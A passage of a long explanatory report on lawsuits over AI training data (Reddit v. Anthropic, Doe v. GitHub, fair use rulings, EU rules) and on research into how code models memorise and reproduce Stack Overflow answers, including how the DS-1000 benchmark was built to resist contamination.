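| Complaint | bots collected posts against the site's rules | AI tools can repeat code without its author's name and licence |
| Main legal basis | the site's user agreement | open-source licences, and a ban on removing copyright information |
| Latest known position | back in a California state court, with no decision on who is right | appeal court rejected the claim about removed information in September 2026; contract claims undecided |

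Neither court has decided whether training a model on public posts or code is lawful.

### Why Reddit did not sue for copyright infringement

Reddit's users own what they write. They give the company a broad licence, but not an exclusive one, and in the United States only a copyright's owner or someone with exclusive rights can sue for infringement. Reddit therefore relied on things it does have: its user agreement, its servers and its relationship with its users. It made five claims under California law, which Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*, lists:

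- breach of contract, because the user agreement forbids scraping
- trespass to chattels, which means interfering with someone's movable property, here Reddit's servers
- interference with Reddit's contracts with its users
- unjust enrichment
- unfair competition

The claim about users' contracts concerns privacy. Reddit promises users some control over their posts, including the ability to delete them, and argues that it cannot keep this promise if a company copies them without an agreement. The argument is fair for stored copies but weaker for trained models, because even a company that pays Reddit for the posts cannot reliably remove one from a model.

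Reddit also alleges that Anthropic said in July 2024 that it had stopped its bots from visiting the site, but that they returned more than 100,000 times. This is very little traffic for a large website, an average of about 300 visits a day over the eleven months before the lawsuit. Stack Overflow would receive 100,000 requests in about a minute and a half at the hourly rate its staff reported. California courts expect proof of harm to the computer system in this kind of trespass claim, so these visits alone probably don't support one. They are more useful as evidence that Anthropic kept collecting posts after saying it had stopped.

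### Anthropic's defence

In July 2025 Anthropic moved Reddit's lawsuit to a federal court, arguing that the "essence" of the case was the unauthorised use of written material, which is a matter for federal copyright law.

The argument relies on preemption, the rule that federal copyright law overrides state claims that do the same job. Courts use a two-part test:

1. Is the material the kind of work that copyright covers?
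2. Is the right claimed under state law equivalent to one of a copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as the right to make copies?

If both answers are yes, the state claim fails. It survives if the person suing must prove an extra element that makes it a different kind of claim.

Judge Trina Thompson largely agreed with Anthropic on the first question, since posts and comments are written works. She disagreed on the second because she thought each claim depended on something other than copying, such as breaking rules about access, impairing servers or misleading Reddit. In March 2026 she sent the case back to the San Francisco Superior Court.

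Her order decides only which court should hear the case. Some of its language is firm, including a finding that the companies are "contractually bound by Reddit's User Agreement". But as Rijo points out, such statements rest on Reddit's allegations, which Anthropic had not yet had to answer. Anthropic's lawyer called the contract "an allegation of a bargain", although he agreed at the hearing that the user agreement allows bots on the site but prohibits scraping. As of late September 2026, there was no reported ruling on the merits.

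Anthropic can raise preemption again as a defence in the state court and can cite a good precedent. In X Corp. v. Bright Data (2024), Judge William Alsup, from the same federal district as Thompson, dismissed X's claims against a company that scraped its users' public posts. He reasoned that X could not use its terms to create a private copyright system for material that other people owned.

Unlike X, Reddit alleges a false statement about the bots and cites promises about deleted posts. Those parts of the complaint have the best chance of surviving. A rule that only forbids copying public posts to train AI looks much more like a copyright restriction.

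Whichever way the preemption question goes, it is important for other AI companies, because fair use is not a defence to breach of contract.

### Missing notices on GitHub code

Doe v. GitHub concerns Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, and Codex, the OpenAI technology behind it. Their developers trained them on public GitHub repositories, many of which have licences that require anyone who copies the code to keep the author's name and copyright notice. The programmers who sued say that Copilot sometimes reproduces their code almost word for word without those notices.

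Judge Miller (2026) explains in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* that three claims remained after two rounds of dismissals and amendments, two of them for breach of contract. The plaintiffs allege in one that the companies broke the open-source licences, and in the other that GitHub broke its own terms, which do not allow it to sell users' content. The defendants can answer the licence claim by arguing that they never needed the licences, because training was fair use and the suggestions are not copies.

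The third claim relies on section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law from 1998. It bars people from removing "copyright management information", such as an author's name or licence terms, if they know or should know that doing so will help someone infringe copyright or hide infringement. It also bars them from distributing copies if they know the information was removed.

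A section 1202 claim has two practical advantages for programmers. Courts have generally not required copyright registration for these claims. Authors of American works must register them with the US Copyright Office before suing for ordinary infringement, which few people do for a GitHub project and fewer still for a forum answer. The law also sets damages of $2,500 to $25,000 per violation, so a successful claim on behalf of thousands of programmers could lead to a very large award.

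### Does the output have to be identical?

In June 2024, the trial judge, Jon Tigar, dismissed the DMCA claim because the programmers had not shown that Copilot's output was identical to their code. That September, he allowed an appeal on this point before the rest of the case had finished, according to Sinatra (2024) in *How a 9th Circ. Identicality Ruling Could Affect AI Cos*. The question on appeal is whether section 1202(b) contains an "identicality" requirement, according to *Doe 1 v. Github*, ChatGPT Is Eating the World's page tracking the appeal.

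A strict requirement that the copy be identical would be easy to evade. Someone could copy a hundred lines, delete the author's name, rename one variable and argue that the result was not identical. But without any such requirement, a programmer who independently wrote a similar function could face a claim for leaving out a notice they had never seen.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for California and other western states, heard the case in February 2026 and ruled on 16 September. It accepted that the programmers could sue because they faced a substantial risk of injury, but it upheld the dismissal. Miller, who wrote the opinion, focused on the words "remove or alter". By the programmers' own account, Copilot predicts likely code from patterns it learned in training. It therefore creates a new work that never had a notice, rather than removing a notice from an existing copy.

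This moves the dispute away from how similar two pieces of code are. Copying a function and deleting the copyright notice above it counts as removal under the wording of the law. If Copilot generates the same function from its training, that is not removal, even if every character matches and readers still get the function without its author's name.

The ruling still allows some claims about output. CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026) notes that strong similarity can still be circumstantial evidence that someone removed a notice. CCIA is a technology trade association that had filed a brief supporting the defendants, so it had no reason to exaggerate this exception.

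Groups representing authors and publishers supported the programmers, while the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights organisation, supported the AI companies. Mullin (2026), in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, calls the result a win for internet users and programmers because a broader reading of the law would have created a new source of liability.

The programmers also wanted to argue that the companies had removed notices when preparing the training data, but the judges held that the programmers had forfeited this "input" theory. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit* reports that the programmers had not given the court sufficient notice of it. The court therefore did not rule on whether the companies broke the law when they prepared the data.

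This is the more important theory for forum posts. The formatted Stack Overflow text for StarCoder 2 had no authors' names, links or licences, and people deliberately designed the process that produced it. That is much closer to removing information from an existing copy. A contributor would still have to prove the necessary knowledge about infringement, which would be difficult when a developer replaced names to protect people's privacy.

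The programmers' contract claims were not part of the appeal and were still undecided when the Ninth Circuit ruled. The day after the ruling, Anthropic cited it against music publishers who accuse the company of removing copyright information from song lyrics (PayAuthors, *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports*, 2026).

### Fair use rulings since 2025

US courts weigh four factors to decide fair use. The two that have mattered most in the AI cases are whether the new use is "transformative", meaning that it has a different purpose from the original, and whether it harms the market for the original.

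| Case | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bartz v. Anthropic | books | training was fair use, but keeping a library of pirated copies was not |
| Kadrey v. Meta | books | training was fair use on the evidence the authors presented |
| Thomson Reuters v. ROSS | summaries of legal rulings | training was not fair use |
| Concord v. Anthropic | song lyrics | undecided when the parties argued for judgment in September 2026 |

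Trial judges in California decided the first two cases in June 2025. Lee (2025), in testimony to the US Senate, agreed with both judges that training serves a highly transformative purpose. But the judges disagreed about market harm. In the Meta case, Judge Vince Chhabria thought that large numbers of machine-written books could harm authors even if none copied a particular book. Judge Alsup rejected that argument in the Anthropic case. The writers suing Meta have since sought permission to appeal, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*.

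Anthropic settled a copyright case over pirated books for $1.5 billion, and Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK* reports that the judge gave final approval in 2026. The settlement is not much help to people who write on forums, because anyone can lawfully read a public Stack Overflow answer.

ROSS was a start-up that trained a legal search tool on material from Westlaw, a competing service. PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence tells the Third Circuit it will petition for rehearing* (2026) reports that the Third Circuit, another federal appeal court, ruled on 29 September 2026 that the training was not fair use. The court stressed that it was not deciding a case about generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. ROSS has asked for a rehearing by the full court.

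The ROSS ruling could support an argument about forums, because coding assistants compete with Stack Overflow for the same users, and there is good evidence that ChatGPT reduced posting there. But the site's owner suffers most of that loss. Someone who gave an answer away would find it much harder to show that they had lost a market for it.

The lyrics case is a closer match in one respect, because Anthropic argues that the lyrics entered its training data as a tiny fraction of publicly available web text. Many forum posts enter training data the same way.

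### The EU's opt-out and disclosure duties

The EU's general exception for text and data mining lets rights holders opt out, normally through a machine-readable reservation. Forum users hold the copyright in their posts, but the site controls the pages. It is unclear whether a site with only a non-exclusive licence can reserve rights for all its users, or whether users can rely on a reservation the site makes without asking them.

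In December 2025, an appeal court in Hamburg held that a stock-photo website's ban on automated copying, written in ordinary English in its terms, was not a machine-readable reservation by the standards of 2021, when the copying took place. Later cases could turn out differently as software gets better at reading ordinary language.

The EU's AI Act also requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to have a policy for identifying and respecting these reservations, and to publish a summary of their training data. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

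Under the official template for the summary, larger companies are asked to name the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content. Contributors could therefore learn from a summary that a company had scraped stackoverflow.com. The summary would not list individual posts or authors, so nobody could use it to check whether a particular answer was in the data.

### Do website rules bind anyone?

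Many more sites began to restrict crawlers after the release of ChatGPT. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who audit AI training data, checked the terms and robots.txt files of about 14,000 web domains (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, *Consent in Crisis*, 2024). The researchers compared current rules with archived versions and weighted each site by how much text it contributed to three public training corpora.

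C4, one of the three, is a cleaned collection of web pages from 2019. By April 2024, robots.txt files fully restricted about 5% of its text and 28% of the text from its most important, actively maintained sites. Most of these restrictions were less than a year old. Terms of use restricted crawling for 45% of the text.

The gap between 5% and 45% exists because many sites forbid scraping in their terms but do not block it in robots.txt, where a crawler would look. This is partly because robots.txt was designed to address crawlers by name and has no standard way to allow search but forbid AI training. Both percentages describe permission to visit the sites again, and developers can still use the copy of C4 from 2019.

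Whether the rules have legal force depends on how a site expresses them and where the dispute takes place:

- **Terms that someone accepts**, for example by creating an account, can form a contract. Terms linked at the bottom of a page are much weaker, and they may not cover every visitor. In 2024, a federal judge in California ruled that Meta's terms did not prohibit a company from scraping public pages while logged out.
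- **robots.txt** is a request. The internet standard that defines it says that its rules are not a form of access authorisation. In December 2025, a federal judge in New York held that ignoring the file does not count as bypassing a technical barrier under the DMCA.
- **Technical barriers** have stronger protection. Reddit is also suing SerpApi, a company that it accuses of evading Google's defences to scrape Reddit posts from search results. Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal* reports that a federal judge in New York let most of that case proceed.
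- **In the EU**, a company that ignores a valid machine-readable reservation loses the general exception for data mining, so robots.txt can have more effect there than in the United States.

Reddit's lawsuit against Anthropic could clarify the first of these points, but a California court's ruling on one user agreement would not make every website's terms enforceable.

### What remains open for a Stack Overflow contributor

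Take old_tom, who posted ten lines of Python in 2016. Suppose a coding assistant now gives those lines to a stranger without his name.

Reddit's case would not help Tom, however it ends. If Reddit wins, the damages go to Reddit, and other platforms will be better placed to sell their users' posts. Tom is not a party to any contract between Stack Overflow and an AI company, and he may prefer to let anyone train on his answer as long as they credit him. If Anthropic wins because copyright law overrides Reddit's terms, users would have clearer control over their posts, but few of them could afford to enforce it.

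Doe v. GitHub is closer to his complaint. After the Ninth Circuit's ruling, he could not bring a DMCA claim in California merely because the assistant left out his name. He would need facts showing that someone removed it from a copy, perhaps while preparing the training data. A decision on the remaining contract claims could show whether US courts will enforce an open licence's credit requirement against an AI company. But those claims concern software licences on GitHub, so a ruling for the programmers might not apply to an answer licensed under CC BY-SA.

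He could also sue for ordinary copyright infringement, a claim that neither case includes. He would have to register his answer, show that ten lines of Python are original enough for copyright, and prove that the assistant copied them rather than producing an obvious solution independently. Proving copying requires evidence about what models actually repeat, which a ruling on contracts or notices cannot provide.

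## Stack Overflow answers that models repeat

To win an ordinary copyright case, old_tom would have to prove that a coding assistant copied his answer. Caspari, Trautsch and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Memorization of Large Language Models Using Answers to Stack Overflow Questions*, looked for this kind of copying by giving language models real questions from the site, only some of which were in the models' pretraining data. They measured how much the replies overlapped with the accepted answers and with other text they could find on the internet.

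Comparing questions from the training data with questions outside it tests whether models answer by recalling the original thread. If they do, replies to the first group should repeat much more existing text. The search has to cover more than the accepted answer because a reply can repeat a paragraph of the Python manual and have nothing in common with that answer.

Many replies were partly assembled from memorised passages, regardless of whether the question was in the training data. So leaving a thread out of a corpus does not stop a model from answering the question with other people's text.

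A match on the web is weaker evidence of memorisation than a match in the training corpus, because the page may be newer than the model, or a chatbot may have written it, as with the answer Dana posted.

Caspari and colleagues also examined the popularity of the programming language, the complexity of the prompt and the randomness of text generation. There are good reasons to expect each to matter. A popular language gives a model more copies of the same code to learn from, while an unusual, detailed request may have no standard answer to repeat. Randomness matters because a model picks one token at a time. If it picks the memorised token with probability p at each step, the probability of repeating a passage of n tokens exactly is:

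P(exact copy) = pⁿ

If a model has a 0.99 probability of reproducing each token, it has about a 61% chance of copying a 50-token passage exactly. If the probability is 0.9, the chance falls to 0.5%. A little randomness can therefore prevent most exact copies, but not recognisable ones, such as the same function with one variable renamed.

### New questions, old answers

Answering a new question often requires old code. Suppose someone asks in 2025 how to sort flight times from several countries. Even if the question is new, the solution may include ten lines that a Stack Overflow user posted in 2016 for parsing a date with a time zone. A model could have learned those lines from the original thread or from any project that copied them. Baltes and Diehl found one popular Java method in 448 different files on GitHub.

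In retraining experiments, researchers removed every training sample that a model could complete word for word, then trained a new model from scratch. The new model could still complete some of the removed samples, because near-duplicates and short overlapping passages remained in the data.

Snippets that appear many times in training data are one reason researchers disagree about what to call memorisation. *Rethinking Memorization Measures and their Implications in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2025) compares several definitions. Under a recollection-based measure, a model has memorised a passage if it can reproduce it, while a counterfactual measure also requires that the model does so better because that passage was in its training data. A snippet with hundreds of copies can count as memorised by the first measure but not by the second.

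A collage is also hard to credit. Suppose an assistant answers the question about flight times with these four passages:

| Passage in the reply | Where else it appears | Who should get credit |
|---|---|---|
| "You can use the datetime module" | thousands of pages | nobody |
| A standard two-line call to that module | the Python manual and many answers | probably nobody |
| Ten lines that handle unusual time zones | Tom's answer and three projects that don't name him | Tom |
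| Two sentences on daylight saving time | one blog | the blogger |

A tool that credits the closest match could name one of the three projects instead of Tom, or Carla instead of Ana. It would also have to skip the first two passages, or it would give readers a long list of sources for text that nobody owns.

### When repetition infringes copyright

Caspari and colleagues point out that many of the memorised snippets were common phrases or code, which copyright does not protect. But they report clear evidence that some copying infringes copyright.

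The point about common code is plausible, since a library's function names leave a programmer little choice about how to call them. A match alone does not establish infringement. A court would also have to consider whether the code is original, whether it was copied, whether the reply contains enough of the protected part, and whether a licence or an exception such as fair use allows the use.

Measuring overlap mainly helps show that text was copied, and how much. A long, unusual passage is unlikely to match by chance, but a three-line loop might. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Memorisation in generative models and EU copyright law*, reproducing fragments word for word may be enough for infringement in the EU, so the copied passage need not be a complete answer.

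Stack Overflow's licence makes it an unusual case. If no copyright exception applies, an assistant's reply that repeats Tom's ten lines could be lawful if it includes his name and a licence notice, but infringing if it doesn't. Measuring the code could not distinguish the two replies, because the code is the same in both.

Carlini, who led some of the first research showing that models can output training examples word for word, is wary of using such results in court. In *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright* (2025), Carlini describes lawyers citing those papers as evidence both for and against infringement, although they were about privacy and security. Copyright cases need different evidence because originality can decide the outcome. If a model trained on hospital records reveals a patient's diagnosis, the harm does not depend on whether the sentence was original.

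### From a few cases to millions of replies

Caspari and colleagues conclude that copyright violation is likely when people use language models at large scale. Some invented numbers show how far a few clear cases can support this. Suppose researchers check 1,000 replies and find three that infringe, a rate of 0.3%, and that assistants give 10 million coding replies a day. The expected number of infringing replies is the rate multiplied by the number of replies:

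| True rate of infringement | Expected infringing replies per day |
|---|---|
| 0.3%, as in the sample | 30,000 |
| 0.06%, the low end of a 95% confidence interval | 6,000 |
| 0.9%, the high end | 90,000 |
| one in a million | 10 |

Even at an infringement rate of one in a million, the chance of a day without any infringement would be only about 0.005%. The claim that infringement is likely at large scale is therefore very safe, as long as at least some of the cases are real.

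The number of infringing replies is far less certain. An estimate based on three cases has a wide margin of error even if the 1,000 replies are typical of real use, and they may not be. People often ask assistants to change their own code, and a stock answer is less likely to fit those requests than a Stack Overflow question. The researchers' legal judgement could also be wrong. If a court rejected two of the three cases, the estimate would fall from 30,000 to 10,000.

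The total also doesn't show how many authors are affected. Thirty thousand replies could contain 30,000 different snippets or the same 50 popular ones. The second is plausible because models memorise repeated text much more easily than text that appears once in their training data.

### How readily code models reproduce their training data

Several older studies tried to find out how much training data code models could reproduce. Their headline figures are high, but each is a percentage of something different:

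- *Unveiling Memorization in Code Models* (2023) took the 100 top-ranked outputs from each of two models and searched for them on GitHub. A match had to be exact and longer than six lines. The search confirmed 81% of the outputs from InCoder, a Meta model, and 75% of those from the first StarCoder.
- *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code* (2023) reports recovering 47% of a set of samples from CodeGen-Mono, a model with 16 billion parameters. The set contained only samples already identified as potentially recoverable.
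- *Copyright Violations and Large Language Models* (2023) found that models had almost completely memorised more than 30% of the problem descriptions tested from LeetCode, a site where programmers practise for job interviews.

None of these figures measures how often ordinary replies copy something. The 81%, for example, comes from outputs chosen because they were likely to be memorised.

Larger models generally memorise more. *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code* found this within model families, but size was not the only influence. The CodeGen2 models memorised about as little as the smallest CodeGen model, which has 350 million parameters, even though some of them are much larger. Of the 13 models tested, 12 had memorised the same 73 samples, which suggests that some text is easy for almost any model to memorise.

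Models probably repeat some Stack Overflow answers mainly because those answers recur in the training data. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts continued training partly trained versions of Pythia, a family of research models, with chosen passages added to the data. The models memorised a passage word for word only after it was repeated a non-trivial number of times. Versions from later in training, which are presumably better models, were more likely to memorise passages.

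Partial repetition is also linked to memorisation. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) examined a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters after fine-tuning on several datasets, including code from The Stack. It counted eight-token overlaps between each passage and the rest of the fine-tuning data, and compared passages that the model had learned in a similar way. In one group of passages from The Stack, the median count was about 6,000 for memorised passages and 3,100 for the others. In another group, the medians were 9,700 and 229. The only exception to this pattern was a collection of company e-mails. Other research suggests that repetition does not fully explain which secrets a model memorises.

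A model is therefore more likely to repeat a Stack Overflow answer that many people have copied. Most of those people did not credit the author, so the copying that makes a model memorise Tom's code also makes his name less likely to appear next to it in the training data.

Popular code is often conventional. Stanford AI Lab's *What is verbatim memorization?* reports that models are more likely to memorise text they already predict well. Much of the code they repeat may therefore be conventional code, which copyright protects least. This fits Caspari and colleagues' finding that many memorised snippets were common.

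*Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code* found that models memorise licence text and data such as dictionaries at higher rates than ordinary code. A model can learn the wording of a common licence from thousands of files, so a licence notice in its output is poor evidence of the licence on the code below it.

After fine-tuning, StarCoder 2 models could reproduce less of their pretraining data, and they were most likely to stop reproducing licence text. Models can also reproduce their fine-tuning data, and smaller models are more likely to do so than larger ones. A company that fine-tunes a small model on its private code could therefore expose that code by releasing the model.

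### Testing for memorisation without the training data

All these methods require researchers to know or guess what a model trained on. Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Learned or Memorized?* by making small changes to the prompt. Performance should drop sharply if the model has memorised the answer, but gradually or not at all if it has learned to solve the problem.

The researchers increase the changes in steps, collect several replies at each step and record the largest drop in average score between consecutive steps as the sensitivity. For example, if the average scores were 0.9, 0.85, 0.4 and 0.35, the sensitivity would be 0.45, the drop from the second step to the third.

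Researchers tested eight openly available code models on 19 benchmarks. StarCoder 2 had sensitivities of up to 0.8 on APPS, a set of programming problems, while Qwen2.5-Coder stayed below 0.4 on most benchmarks. The APPS result is a useful check on the method because the researchers knew that StarCoder 2 had been trained on those problems.

High sensitivity does not prove memorisation, since, as Djiré and colleagues acknowledge, a model may also fail on the changed prompt because it never learned the subject well. Low sensitivity is also ambiguous when a snippet has hundreds of slightly different copies, because a model that has memorised several versions may easily handle a renamed variable.

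### Models from 2026

Newer models can reproduce far more than a ten-line answer. In *E2E-SWE*, Ding, Bi and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to build 186 complete programs, each based on a public GitHub project. For each program, the models got an empty folder and a written description of what the program should do. They had no internet access to look up the original code, so any long stretch of it in their work probably came from memory.

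Ding and colleagues divided the code into overlapping runs of 12 tokens. G is the set of runs in the model's program, counting repeats, and R is the set in the original:

overlap = |G ∩ R| / |G|

If a model's program has 1,000 runs and 600 of them also appear in the original, the overlap is 60%. The table shows eight of the 13 models:

| Model | Highest overlap in any program | Programs over 50% | Programs over 75% | Programs that passed all tests |
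|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 98.4% | 30 | 13 | 65.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.8% | 25 | 10 | 67.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.5% | 24 | 8 | 51.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 94.5% | 4 | 2 | 42.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.9% | 2 | 1 | 43.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 0 | 0 | 22.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 14.4% | 0 | 0 | 61.2% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 11.1% | 0 | 0 | 45.2% |

Some overlap is unavoidable, because the description fixes the names of public functions and programmers share many habits. But GPT-5.6 Sol passed nearly as many tasks as Claude Fable 5 without exceeding 14.4% overlap on any of them. Passing therefore did not require writing the original code, and the highest overlap scores are strong evidence of memorisation.

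Memorisation has not steadily declined as models have improved. Claude Opus 4.6 never exceeded a third, whereas the later Opus 4.8 exceeded half on 24 programs. The differences between companies are just as large, and may come from their training data, their training methods or filters on what their models write. Ding and colleagues work at Meta, whose Muse Spark had the lowest maximum, but they define the measure precisely enough for others to repeat the measurement.

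Repeating the original did not help the models much in passing the tests. Programs with more than 50% overlap had a success rate 0.6 percentage points lower than the same model's other programs for Fable 5, 5.3 points higher for Opus 4.8 and 9.6 points higher for Opus 5. Each model had only 24 to 30 such programs, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

The results cover whole GitHub projects, so they do not show how often models repeat Stack Overflow answers. They show that some recent models can reproduce long stretches of code when given a description that resembles a project in their training data. Whether that breaks a licence depends on each project's terms and on whether the model also reproduces the required notices, which Ding and colleagues did not measure.

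*DSEffi-Bench* (2026) tests 16 models on 1,000 data-science tasks based on Stack Overflow questions, 904 from questions asked before June 2024 and 96 from later ones. The pass rate was on average 3.5% lower on the later tasks. GPT-5.4 fell from 67.6% to 60.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 59.3% to 63.5%. With only 96 later tasks, a pass rate near 60% has a standard error of about five percentage points, so either change could be due to chance.

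The small average difference fits Caspari and colleagues' finding that it matters little whether a model has seen a question before, but the comparison measures whether the code works, not whether the model copied it. The June 2024 dividing line is also early for models released in 2026, which may have trained on many of the later questions too.

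## DS-1000: a test made from Stack Overflow questions

Stack Overflow appeals to test makers because its questions describe real problems and many have good answers. But most of those answers had been public for years when developers trained the models, so a high score may only reflect memorisation. For *DS-1000*, Lai, Li and colleagues (2022) altered the questions to try to stop models from relying on memorised answers.

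### How the test was built

DS-1000 has 1,000 problems covering seven Python libraries for data science, such as NumPy for arrays of numbers and Pandas for tables. Five of the authors spent about 1,200 hours on it:

1. They collected Stack Overflow questions with an accepted answer, at least one vote and 1,000 views. They ranked these by votes and views, allowing for the extra time that older questions have had to collect both.
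2. From a random pool of 4,500, they chose 451 questions that they could test automatically. Many of the others asked for an explanation instead of code.
3. They wrote runnable code around each question, with a gap for the model to fill. They based the reference solutions on highly voted answers and corrected mistakes. In one case, the top answer had ignored part of the question.
4. They wrote tests, 1.6 per problem on average. About a fifth of the problems also restrict how the code is written, for example by forbidding slow loops.
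5. They made 549 altered versions of the questions and added them to the 451 originals.

| Version | Problems | Example of a change | Does the original solution still work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 451 | none | yes |
| Reworded | 152 | a longer sample input | yes |
| Changed meaning | 235 | exponentials instead of inverses | no |
| Harder rewrite | 162 | lowest instead of highest, with the result in a different shape | usually not |

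A model could pass 603 of the problems by recalling the original solution and fitting it into the code provided. The paper's summary says that models "cannot answer them correctly by memorizing the solutions", but this is true of at most the 397 problems in the last two rows.

### The numpy-100 experiment

Lai and colleagues demonstrated the danger of test contamination with numpy-100, a set of 100 short NumPy exercises from the library's mailing list, its documentation and Stack Overflow. GitHub users had copied the set more than 4,700 times, so a model's training data probably contained many copies of the solutions if it included public code.

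The researchers made altered versions of 20 of the exercises. They had Codex-002, the best publicly available code model at the time, answer each version ten times.

| Version of the exercise | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original | 72.5% |
| Reworded | 50.8% |
| Changed meaning | 23.6% |

After a change of meaning, the model still gave the answer to the original exercise in 36% of cases.

To see why that last figure matters, suppose an exercise asks for the largest value in the array [12, 19, 7]. The solution is `np.max(a)`, which gives 19. If the researchers only reword the request, the same solution works. If they ask for the smallest value instead, the solution becomes `np.min(a)`, which is no harder. A model could respond to the new request in several ways:

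| Reply | Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| `np.min(a)` | 7 | correct |
| `np.sort(a)` | the whole array in order | misunderstood the request |
| `np.smallest(a)` | an error | does not know the library |
| `np.max(a)` | 19 | recalled the original solution |

The last three replies lower the score equally. The score could also fall without any memorisation, because the new wording is unclear or the new task is harder. Repeating the old answer is much more specific evidence of memorisation, since a confused model can go wrong in many ways and is unlikely to keep producing the exact solution to a question it was not asked. If the 36% is a share of all answers, these repeats make up almost half of the wrong ones.

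An individual match with the original solution can still come from an ordinary mistake rather than memorisation. One exercise asks for the position of the 100th element in a 6 × 7 × 8 array. Python counts from zero, so the solution uses the number 99. The altered version asks for the 99th element, which requires 98. A model that doesn't count from zero will write 99, as in the original solution. Asking for the 50th element would have avoided the problem.

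Twenty exercises are enough to support the main finding. Ten answers to the same exercise are not independent, so the cautious approach is to treat each exercise as one observation. Each score then has a standard error of about 10 points. The 49-point drop after a change of meaning is about 3.5 times the standard error of the difference, too large to attribute to chance. The 22-point drop after rewording is only about 1.5 times that standard error and could be due to chance.

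The experiment is therefore good evidence that Codex answered some very widely copied exercises from memory. Few Stack Overflow questions have thousands of copies, so the experiment is a poor guide to them in general. Lai and colleagues also don't explain how they selected the 20 exercises.

### Perturbation as a method

The same kinds of change had a much smaller effect on DS-1000 itself. Lai and colleagues compared Codex's scores on altered problems with its scores on the originals:

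| Change | Score on originals | Score on altered versions | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded | 53.2% | 49.8% | 3.4 |
| Changed meaning | 47.2% | 38.2% | 9.0 |
| Harder rewrite | 46.8% | 21.0% | 25.8 |

They suggest that Codex had memorised some Stack Overflow solutions, but fewer than it had from numpy-100, because the internet has fewer copies of them. This fits the evidence that models mostly memorise repeated text. The 3.4-point drop could easily be due to chance because it was measured on at most 152 altered problems. The largest drop is weak evidence of memorisation because Lai and colleagues made those problems harder on purpose.

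*On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024) recommends that a perturbed problem look similar to the original, need the same method at about the same difficulty, and have a different answer. Of DS-1000's perturbations, only the 235 that change a problem's meaning are designed to meet all of these conditions. Rewording a problem leaves its solution unchanged, so a model that repeats the old solution is still correct.

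Some researchers deliberately break the rule about difficulty. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) alters mathematics problems so that the original method no longer works, and reports subtle memorisation that goes beyond repeating text. Such changes can reveal when a model applies a familiar method where it does not fit, but a lower score may also mean that the new problem is harder.

Small differences in scores need careful statistical testing. *MathConstruct* (2025) used a model to reword competition problems and compared 12 models on both versions. One model, o1-mini, scored 4.0 points lower on the reworded problems, with a margin of error of 3.6 points. That drop was significant by itself, but not after correction for the 12 comparisons.

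### After the altered problems were published

Lai and colleagues published the altered problems with their reference solutions, and anyone can download the test from XLang NLP Lab's *DS-1000* page on Hugging Face. A newer model can therefore memorise the solution to an altered problem as easily as the solution to the original, so the changes protect the test only against models trained before its release.

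In *Knowledge-Enhanced Program Repair for Data Science Code*, Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) still cite DS-1000's changes to the original questions as a defence against data leakage, although one of the models they tested, GPT-4o mini, came out in 2024, after DS-1000 was published. Contamination matters less in their study than it would in a ranking of models, because they mainly compare ways of repairing code with the same model.

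Developers can try to keep the test out of their training data. StarCoder 2's team deleted documents that matched text from DS-1000's prompts. This can catch copies of the test, but it can easily miss the original Stack Overflow threads because Lai and colleagues edited the questions and added code. Reworded copies are also hard to find. *DVD* (2026) describes a mathematics problem about 16 students in a competition that was reworded to be about sixteen participants in a contest. A detector that relied on surface similarity did not flag the reworded version.

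A developer could delete the 451 original threads from a corpus with almost no loss of training data, but copies of the solutions would remain on mirror sites and in GitHub projects.

### Scores since 2022

Scores on DS-1000 have more than doubled. The test's own results page, *DS1000*, covers models up to 2024. *AstaBench* (2025) includes DS-1000 in a collection of tests for AI agents. Ai2, the research institute that runs AstaBench, reserves 100 problems for development and scores agents on the other 900. *Competing at Every Price Point with Agentic Evolution* (Borthwick, 2026) gives the results as of 20 November 2026.

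| Source | Model or system | Score |
|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 | Codex-002 | 38.6% |
| DS-1000 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.3% |
| DS-1000 | GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 59.9% |
| *AstaBench* | GPT-4o | 43.7% |
| *AstaBench* | GPT-5 mini | 71.0% |
| Borthwick | Gemini 3.1 Pro in a general-purpose agent | 84.9% |
| Borthwick | RoboPhD, several models combined | 87.3% |

RoboPhD's winning program has models from three companies write solutions, then runs the solutions and looks for a majority result. If the results disagree, it queries more models.

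GPT-4o's two scores differ by 16 points, probably because the prompts, the agent software or the model version were different. Codex's score fell by only 9 points when Lai and colleagues changed the meaning of problems, so comparing scores from different sources cannot reveal an effect of that size from contamination.

A model that had memorised only the original Stack Overflow solutions could pass at most about 60% of the problems. To score near 85%, a model must be able to solve the altered problems or have memorised their published solutions. Skill probably explains much of the difference, since *DSEffi-Bench* found that recent models did nearly as well on newer Stack Overflow questions as on older ones. A more direct test would be to change the meaning of the problems again and count how often models give the old solutions.

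### DSCodeBench

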